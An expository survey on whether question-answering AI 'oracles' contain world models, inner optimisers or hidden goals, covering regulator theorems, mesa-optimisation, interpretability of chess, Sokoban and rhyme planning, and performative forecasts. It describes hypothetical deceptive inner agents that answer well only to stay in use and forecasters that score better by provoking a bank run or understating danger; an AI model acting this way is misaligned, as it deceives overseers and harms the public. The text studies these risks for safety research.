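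*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses a thermostat as its typical example. Suppose cold and warm days are equally likely. On a cold day, a room is at 20 degrees if the heater is on and at 10 if it is off. On a warm day, the room is at 20 with the heater off. A thermostat that heats on every cold day and never on a warm one keeps the room at 20, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it heats on only 80% of cold days, the room is at 20 with probability 0.9 and at 10 with probability 0.1, and the entropy rises to about 0.47 bits.

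The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that have different results, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action with the more common result. If several actions have the same result, the simplest regulator uses just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions follow from the system's states by a fixed rule. They acknowledge that regulators that aren't models can be equally successful, but these are needlessly complex.

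This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a cellar stays at 20 degrees in all weather as long as nobody heats it. A heater that is always off is an optimal regulator, and its response to each state follows a fixed rule, so it counts as a model of the weather. The entropy criterion doesn't require a good outcome, since a room that is always at 50 degrees also has zero entropy. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition of an internal model in such results is "far too permissive" and covers systems that don't use an internal model.

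Wentworth made a similar complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He pointed out that a regulator could copy the state of the system and still count as a model of it, and that the proof assumes the regulator already has perfect information about that state. His corrected theorem shows only that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then acts on it; the optimal regulator itself need not do this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes a further assumption, so that the outcome can be partly random.

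Wentworth then found conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- It receives information in two rounds and has to remember something from the first round until it decides.
- Memory is expensive, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second round can set it many different problems. For any two different conclusions it might have drawn from the first round, at least one of these problems has a different best answer.

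Under these conditions, the information the regulator stores is equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states after the first round.

Suppose the vaccine machine reads the results of a trial and keeps only a summary. Officials then tell it what a factory would cost, on a scale where a working vaccine is worth 1, and ask whether to build one. The right answer is yes if the probability that the vaccine works is higher than the cost. If the cost is 0.75, the answer should be yes at a probability of 0.9 and no at 0.6, so the summary has to distinguish these two cases. But if two sets of trial results both lead to a probability of 0.6, storing them differently would waste memory. The smallest sufficient summary is therefore the probability itself. If officials could only ask about a factory that costs 0.5, the machine could store a single yes or no.

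Wentworth's conditions fit an oracle unusually well, because an oracle learns about the world first and finds out later what people want to know. His theorem gives a reason to expect an oracle to contain beliefs, but it doesn't establish what else is inside, and the utility that the oracle maximises could just be a score for correct answers. Real networks don't make perfect decisions or use as little memory as possible, so the theorem describes an ideal that they may only approach.

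### Causal knowledge in systems that adapt

A machine trained on one hospital's records may fail at another where doctors use different treatments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a system must know to cope with such changes. They measured performance by regret, the gap between the system's expected score and the best possible one.

They conclude that if a system has low regret after a sufficiently wide range of changes, one can recover a causal model from its choices. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

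For example, suppose researchers infect a known share q of their mice, and each of the remaining mice has an unknown probability p of being infected naturally. A machine has to predict whether a randomly chosen mouse is infected, and it scores 1 if it is right. The probability of infection is q + (1 − q)p, so the machine should switch from "no" to "yes" when this passes one half. If we slowly raise q and the machine switches at q = 0.375, we can work out that p is 0.2 without asking the machine for it, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

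The same approach can reveal which of two things causes the other. Infection causes fever, so curing the infection lowers the fever, but a drug that only lowers fever leaves the infection unchanged. Records in which fever and infection occur together do not generally show which causes which. But a machine that keeps giving good answers after both kinds of treatment must respond to them differently, so we can infer the direction of causation from its responses.

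Richens and Everitt prove that perfect choices after every such change reveal the whole causal model of the variables that affect the score, except in some finely tuned cases. If the choices are imperfect, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices.

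These theorems assume that the system's decision does not affect the things it is judging. This excludes a robot that moves objects around but includes classifiers and programs that predict a number. So although the paper is about "agents", its proofs cover a question-answerer whose only objective is accuracy. If the vaccine machine stayed reliable after any change to the virus, the patients or their treatment, it would have to contain causal knowledge about them, but it would not need a preference about what happens to the patients.

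The assumption about changes is demanding, because the system must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for systems that do act on their environment. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. These transition probabilities make up the world model that the researchers want to recover.

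The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as an ideal agent. It doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

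The researchers recover the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a factory robot can start a batch of vaccine, and that each batch succeeds with probability 0.3. We tell the robot to do one of two things:

- Press the red button, then make ten batches of which at most k succeed.
- Press the green button, then make ten batches of which more than k succeed.

The robot's first move shows which result it treats as more likely. The probability of at most two successes is 0.38, so with k = 2 an ideal robot presses green. The probability of at most three is 0.65, so with k = 3 it presses red. We raise k until the robot switches to red, which happens at three out of ten and gives an estimate of 0.3.

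A less reliable robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot only has to do half as well as an ideal one, so it might switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. We would then estimate that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4.

In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

N batches correspond to a goal of depth 2N + 1. With P = 0.3 and an ideal robot, the formula allows an error of up to 0.145 after ten batches and 0.0145 after a thousand. If the robot does only half as well as an ideal one, the limit after a thousand batches is still about 0.02. An agent that handles very long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if it often fails. Its estimates for rare events can still be poor, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a small probability.

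The researchers tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents were built with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is already there. Only the theorem supports the claim about agents built without such a model.

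The result changes for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be reached immediately after the first action, we can't derive any bounds on the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. Suppose a robot has to press whichever of two buttons is more likely to open a door. It needs to know which button is better, but not whether that button works 90% of the time or 2%. Goals that take more steps require it to weigh such probabilities against each other.

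An oracle, which gives one answer and stops, may still need a world model. The 2025 theorem concerns only what people can infer from actions when the goals change and the environment stays the same. The 2024 theorem gives a different result for one-off decisions because it changes the environment instead. We can also ask an oracle directly how likely a batch is to succeed. If it answers such questions accurately, its answers already make up a world model.

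Richens and colleagues mention oracles as one proposal for avoiding the dangers of agents, and describe them as essentially world models. They suggest their method might help with safety, because people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But to get an oracle this way, someone would first have to build the agent and get it to cooperate with a very large number of questions.

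*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

The main limitation of the 2025 theorem is that the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its choices encode one. The researchers say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. We could use the two buttons to recover all the transition probabilities from the table, although nothing inside it represents a probability or compares two plans.

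### Coherence and utility functions

The theorems about world models assume a system that is already competent at some task. Another argument tries to show that an advanced system will have a goal. It holds that such a system will avoid choices that others can exploit, and that any system that avoids those choices behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

Suppose a machine prefers vaccine A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange a vaccine for one it prefers. If it starts with A, someone can sell it C, then B, then A again, so it pays $3 to end up where it started. A machine whose preferences form a consistent ranking can't lose money this way. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds conditions for choices between gambles. If a machine's preferences satisfy all of the theorem's conditions, there is a utility function such that the machine always prefers the gamble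 with the higher expected utility.

The theorem describes a system's choices, not the process that produces them. *Ideal agent*, an article by the agent foundations group Dovetail, calls this description "purely behavioral" and distinguishes it from an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. The same problem affects a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both a utility function and a set of beliefs from a system's choices. Richens and colleagues note that one might be able to fit both to a system that acts completely at random, which wouldn't show that the system had learned anything.

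Karnofsky's remark that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions also applies here, as long as the function can depend on the whole history. A broken machine that answers every question with the word "blue" maximises utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it always answers "blue" and 0 to every other history. The machine that paid 3 to get vaccine A back also maximises utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to histories in which it accepts every exchange.

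We learn nothing new about the machine by writing down such a function. We can't use it to predict that the first machine will seek power or resist repair. To predict either, we have to assume that the utility depends on something more specific, such as how many people are ill at the end of the year. But then we have assumed that the machine has goals about the world, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. An oracle can be perfectly coherent if its utility is 1 for each correct answer to the question it was asked, and it would have no reason to prefer that anyone recovers.

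The argument also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose it can't compare vaccine A, which is very effective, with vaccine B, which is very safe. It prefers A+, a slightly cheaper version of A, to A, but it still can't compare A+ with B. It therefore isn't indifferent between A and B, because if it were, it would prefer A+ to B.

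A trader might now try to exploit the machine by exchanging its A+ for B, and then B for A. The machine could accept either exchange alone, but after both it would have A, which is worse than A+. It can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than something it has already given up. After exchanging A+ for B, it refuses A, but if it had started with B, it could have accepted A. No single ranking of the three vaccines explains both decisions, so the machine can avoid this kind of exploitation without a complete ranking of outcomes.

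One can still fit a utility function to this machine by letting the function depend on the history of exchanges, but the same method works for any machine, including the one that always answers "blue".

### What follows for an oracle

We can compare these results by applying each one to a lookup table. The table doesn't search while it runs, so a result that holds for it can't be evidence of search.

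| Result | What it yields | Can a lookup table satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A fixed response to each state of a system | Yes |
| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | Stored beliefs about the system | Partly: it must store the beliefs, but it can look up each decision from them |
| Richens and Everitt | A causal model that people can recover from choices | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that people can recover from choices | Yes |
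| Coherence arguments | A utility function that fits the choices | Yes |
| *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* | A world model, a planner and values | No, because of the length limit, but nobody has proved the result |

Only the unproved result would imply that the system contains a search process, and it would also need the length limit, or something like it, to rule out other ways of producing the same behaviour. Real machines have limited memory, so lookup tables of this size are not a practical alternative for the vaccine machine. But other compact programs might be practical, and no theorem here shows that an agent is the only short program that would work.

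The results about world models also hold in only one direction. Richens and colleagues assume that a system pursues many goals competently and conclude that it has a world model. Finding a world model in an oracle therefore wouldn't show that it pursues goals.

A world model still affects how dangerous a system could be. Richens and Everitt point out that someone with an accurate causal model can use it to find good policies for any objective that depends on the variables it covers. An oracle good enough to design vaccines for unfamiliar viruses would therefore contain much of what an agent needs. Adding an objective and a search could turn it into an agent, and this might happen deliberately or as an unintended result of training.

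## Whether training for a task builds an optimiser inside the function

The theorems about world models leave open whether training also adds a search and an objective. Suppose engineers train the vaccine machine only to give correct answers about viruses. Its training score doesn't depend on how it reaches those answers. It might apply rules of thumb learned during training, or it might search for a good answer to each question, which would require a standard for comparing candidates.

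*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the best-known account of how such a search could arise. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is only a product of optimisation, like the watch in Yudkowsky's example.

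Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the network it finds also runs a search, that network is an inner optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser". The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

### Why training might favour a program that searches

The argument assumes that good performance takes a certain amount of optimisation, which we can measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits pick out about one policy in a thousand. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning heuristics that the network then applies without searching, or it can build a network that does some of the optimisation itself by searching whenever it receives a problem.

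Heuristics have to cover every problem that might come up, while a search only has to solve the problem at hand. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a simple model. There are N kinds of problem, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits in total. It takes f(x) of them to build a search that contributes x bits to any problem, and training divides the rest equally among the N kinds. Each problem then gets

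(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation, and training favours the x that makes this number largest.

To see how this works, let P be 1,000 and let f(x) be x²:

| Kinds of problem | Bits per problem from heuristics alone | Best value of x | Bits per problem with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 35 |

A search is barely worth building for two kinds of problem, but it supplies more than half of the optimisation when there are 40. So a machine that only answers questions about influenza might manage with heuristics, while one that answers any question in science might do much better with a search.

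Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that each kind of problem needs a completely different policy. Much of what a biologist learns from one virus also applies to the next, and where heuristics carry over like this, training doesn't have to be spread so thinly across problems.

They also argue that a search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general maze-solver even if the network only sees one maze.

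### Conditions for and against

Hubinger and colleagues expect inner optimisers to be more likely under these conditions:

- The tasks are so varied that most problems are new to the network.
- Training favours functions with short descriptions.
- The network is large, or it can store intermediate results and return to them.
- The task involves people. A network that can reason about how people pursue goals may be able to use the same machinery to pursue goals itself.

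Other conditions make them less likely:

- The tasks are narrow.
- Training penalises running time, so it pays to prepare heuristics in advance.
- Programmers supply the search themselves, as in AlphaZero, and the network only has to guide it.
- Most of a search algorithm has to be in place before it improves performance. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach such an algorithm.

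How computation is divided between training and use also matters. In 2019, developers typically spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured heuristics. Reasoning models have shifted this balance because they may do a lot of computation for a single answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a paper mostly about chess, describes such models as guiding a search through possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the successful chains back into the model. Some of the search that Hubinger and colleagues expected inside networks may therefore take place in written text, where people can at least read it.

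### An objective that nobody chose

If training does produce an inner optimiser, the objective of its search need not be the one that the engineers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_inner(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, and θ* for the setting that training selects. π_θ is the resulting policy, O_base is the engineers' objective, and O_inner is the network's own. The first line contains the policy but not O_inner, so training can't distinguish between two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training problems.

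"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a program rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either objective earns full reward until someone puts the program in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

The vaccine machine could have the same problem if experts graded its answers. It might search for the answer most likely to be correct, or for the one the graders are most likely to approve. The two searches give the same answers until someone asks a question that the experts are wrong about.

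Training may even favour the wrong objective, because a substitute can be easier to compute. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about having descendants. To see why stubbing a toe is bad, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. A penalty on running time could therefore make any inner optimisers that arise more likely to have substitute objectives, even if it makes inner optimisers less likely overall. A later section examines Fornasiere and colleagues' attempt to bound the probability that their own training method yields a dangerous predictor.

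The definition of an optimiser covers machines that might use the same search procedure but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A machine that searches through molecules for the one that binds most tightly to a virus is an optimiser, since it has an explicit objective. But that objective only ranks molecules and doesn't depend on whether anyone makes them. A machine that searches through answers for the one that graders will approve has to predict how people will react, so it chooses its output for an effect on the world.

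Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Could the smallest circuit contain an agent?

If a preference for short programs can favour inner agents, a preference for programs that do little computation might exclude them. In *Open question*, Christiano explored this possibility by asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest logic gates, could be a "daemon". A daemon is an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals. One in the vaccine machine, for example, might answer well because it has worked out that engineers keep only the machines that do.

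Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not be a daemon. Suppose a circuit uses 900 gates to work out the right vaccine and 100 to work out whether printing it serves the circuit's goals. In training, the answer to the second question is always yes. An engineer could then remove the 100 gates and have the circuit always print the vaccine. The new circuit could never decide to mislead anyone, and it would solve the problem equally well with fewer gates, so the original was not the smallest.

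But a real circuit may not divide so neatly. Its parts could be tangled together, or even encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to establish this without showing how to build it. Christiano also had no precise definition of a daemon.

A commenter pointed out that evolution seems to have produced agents because it had too little computation. The smallest circuit that matched humans at leaving descendants might aim at food and friendship, because these are easier to plan for than descendants. It would keep pursuing them after they stopped leading to descendants, as the humans in Soares's example do.

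Christiano agreed, and concluded that his argument plausibly applies only to agents that value a result of good answers, such as staying in use, and not to agents that value something that leads to good answers. He thought the second kind was more likely but easier to deal with because people can test them in a wide range of situations. An agent that answers well only to stay in use would be looking for an opportunity its testers had missed.

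Hubinger replied with a counterexample based on learning. Suppose the problem is to classify any image, given some labelled examples of the categories. With enough categories, storing a solution for each would take too many gates, so the smallest circuit would contain a learning procedure that finds a suitable classifier and runs it. Although the procedure is as small as possible, the programs it finds need not be, and if it ever finds a deceptive agent, the smallest circuit will run that agent.

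If fast learning sometimes produces deceptive agents, as this reply assumes, then making the outer circuit as small as possible would not be enough to exclude them. Because the reply assumes this rather than proving it, it doesn't show that the smallest circuit for any real task contains such an agent. A later commenter on *Open question* found the counterexample reasonably convincing, but hoped that engineers could reward the inner learning procedure for taking the same precautions as the outer one.

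Real training doesn't search for the smallest circuit. An ordinary network of fixed size does about the same amount of computation in each pass whatever it has learned, so leaving out a calculation saves no computation. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic training strongly favours simplicity. We learn more about whether training builds optimisers by examining trained networks.

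### Strong chess without an explicit search

Chess is a natural test because the best programs have long relied on search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, which explores possible moves and replies.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained plain networks to play chess at a high level. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy more than 24 years. The networks were then trained to predict these estimates. To play, the largest network predicted the value of each legal move, and a few lines of ordinary code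 chose the move with the highest value.

This network achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles by finding every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. AlphaZero solved 95.6% using a search through 400 simulated continuations.

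The network was still weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. With 50 milliseconds per move, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and in a tournament between programs it was rated 2711 to the network's 2299. The network's Lichess rating also depended on its opponents, and was only 2299 against other programs.

Training thus compressed most of the results of Stockfish's earlier search into a function that evaluates moves directly. These results count against the claim that a program needs an explicit search during play to be strong at chess. They don't rule out a search hidden within the network, because Ruoss and colleagues did not look for one.

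The network also sometimes drew games from positions it had rated as winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. The network had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could begin one checkmate and then switch to another. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the moves when the top five all looked almost certain to win.

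### Looking ahead within a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of the network in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program at the time. Leela normally combines this network with a tree search, but the researchers removed the search, so the network chose a move in a single pass. It had 109 million parameters in 15 layers.

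They started from 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since these might not require looking ahead, and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In a typical example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. If Leela looks ahead, its internal activity should contain information about the rook's move before it has moved the knight.

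Leela keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, recorded the network's activity, and copied the activity for one square into a run on the original board. Doing this for the square where the rook would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 at the tenth layer, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding those directly involved in the change or the first move, the most influential produced an average fall of only 0.55.

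One component carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. When the researchers set a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that type in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe to read the player's move after next from Leela's activity. It predicted the correct destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random internal numbers.

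The interference gives stronger evidence than a probe alone could, because the network might contain information about a future move without using it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position.

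### When look-ahead loses to habit

A network can also look ahead, find the right move and play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each of its layers. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of them ending in checkmate, in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The same filters yielded 23,601 solved puzzles.

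The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could still identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with that move's square still made the winning move less likely. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

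Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet ones. The researchers suspected that its last layers had learned a preference for cautious play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it caused some new mistakes.

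The training objective did not cause these failures. Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the winning move. The objective would therefore have rewarded the right move, but positions like these had probably never occurred in training.

This complicates the picture of an inner optimiser, in which a search finds the option that best meets some objective and the system then carries it out. In Leela, looking ahead is one influence on the move, and a learned habit can outweigh it. Someone who found a planner inside the vaccine machine would still have to work out how much it controlled the answers.

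### Learned planning in Sokoban

The closest match to the definition of an inner optimiser comes from a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines this network, which learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure, but they let it do three rounds of internal computation before each move.

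The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained small probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's internal activity than with the picture of the board, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves.

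Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes change as the network computed. In one example, the network started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and worked on several at once. This resembles a known method called bidirectional search.

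The researchers then altered the routes inside the network and found they could steer it into carrying out different plans. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time. These results show that training can produce a planner without anyone programming one.

The experiment is less informative about oracles, because the engineers trained this network to act in an environment where it had to plan ahead to avoid disaster. Its plans concern the boxes on the board. The probes showed which moves it planned but not what standard it used to compare them, so they don't establish whether the network represents an explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires.

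### Planning a rhyme

Language models are closer to the vaccine machine, because they are first trained to predict text. To write a rhyming couplet, a model must end the second line on a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the rest of the line has to lead up to that word. The model could choose the word early and write towards it, or write most of the line and then look for any rhyme that fits.

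*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning of this kind into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word before reaching it. In backward planning, this representation influences the words in between. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". The study reports evidence of both stages in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers obtained a fixed pattern by comparing the models' average internal activity in different cases, and could alter both stages by adding this pattern to that activity.

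They add that the mechanisms resemble those Lindsey and colleagues described in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), that work found evidence that the plan moves to the line break, before the model writes any of the next line.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a much less tidy result for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers tried to redirect its rhymes with six standard methods, including adding patterns to its activity, but none ever produced the intended rhyme. Adding patterns did work on facts. A pattern that represented the difference between France and Germany changed the answer "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, while the probability of success was below 0.5% for each of 20 groups of rhymes. The researchers could redirect the rhymes only with a method that first breaks the activity down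 into many separate features, few of which are active at once.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the success of simple patterns across 23 models. The two studies may have altered the activity at different points or counted success differently. At the least, the disagreement shows that several standard tools can fail to detect a plan that influences a model's output.

*Where's the Plan?* likewise treats a successful probe as weaker evidence than a successful intervention. By this standard, the strongest evidence for planned rhymes comes from the interventions.

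Planning a rhyme means planning over one line of verse. People who write couplets plan their rhymes, so doing something similar helps a model predict couplets well. The model can do this without any preference about what the reader does with the poem.

### How far the plans reach

The plans that researchers have found in these networks are about checkmates, boxes and line endings. The chess and Sokoban networks could hardly have had wider aims, since their inputs describe nothing outside the game. Finding no wider aims in them is therefore weak evidence about a machine whose training covers laboratories, officials and its own servers. A search inside that machine could rank many more kinds of outcome.

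The same methods could help test the vaccine machine for such aims. Suppose researchers found the internal activity that represents how officials will react to an answer. They could change it to represent a different reaction, leave everything about the virus unchanged, and ask again which recipe works. If the machine named a different recipe, it would be choosing its answer partly for the reaction. This resembles the earlier test in which officials always make the recipe that the machine doesn't name, but it wouldn't rely on the machine believing what the testers told it.

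If the answer stayed the same, the researchers would have learned much less. They might have altered the wrong activity, as six methods apparently did with the rhymes in Gemma. Or the machine might have forecast the reaction, but some other habit outweighed the forecast on this question, as caution outweighs look-ahead in Leela. Such a forecast could still determine its answer to the next question.

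## Predictions that change what they predict

The test with two recipes relies on a question whose correct answer stays the same however readers react. For many useful questions, the correct answer depends on that reaction. Suppose a finance ministry asks a machine how likely customers are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and then publishes the answer. Customers will read it before they decide what to do, so the machine has to forecast their reaction to answer correctly. This may let a machine that only makes predictions steer what happens, although forecasting the reaction is no sign of a hidden goal.

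A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of the event predicted. If p is the published probability of an event, let f(p) be the chance of the event once people have read p. The forecast is self-consistent if

p = f(p)

Suppose the bank's customers stay calm if the published forecast is below 0.5, and a run on the bank then has a probability of 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they panic, and the probability is 0.99. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong because the probability would then be 0.05, and a forecast of 0.7 would be wrong because it would be 0.99. Only 0.05 and 0.99 are self-consistent. A machine could honestly publish either one, but the bank would probably survive if it published 0.05 and would almost certainly fail if it published 0.99.

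*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem to a debate about whether anyone can correctly predict social events in public. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

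If the outcome does jump, there may be no such forecast. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of a run is 0.02 with a rescue and 0.9 without one, so every forecast the ministry could publish is wrong. That isn't necessarily bad. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

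### Why an accurate forecaster may do better by causing the panic

Proper scoring rules are often used to pay forecasters and to train AI systems. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score from reporting the probability it believes. One example is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

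The bank breaks the assumption. With natural logarithms, the expected losses of its two self-consistent forecasts are

- at 0.05: −(0.05 log 0.05 + 0.95 log 0.95) ≈ 0.199
- at 0.99: −(0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log 0.01) ≈ 0.056

A system that minimises its loss on published forecasts therefore does better by causing the panic, even without any preference about banks, because a bank run with a probability of 0.99 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.05.

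The best-scoring forecast in this example is true only because customers react to 0.98 exactly as they react to 0.99. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is usually false.

Suppose the customers of a second bank react gradually, so that f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.2. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, publishing 0.2 gives an expected penalty of 0.16. But publishing 0.05 gives the lowest possible expected penalty, about 0.149, even though the chance of a run is then about 0.16. Understating the danger makes the forecast less accurate, but it also calms customers, which makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

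Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some reactions to the forecast. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. Under a squared-error score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

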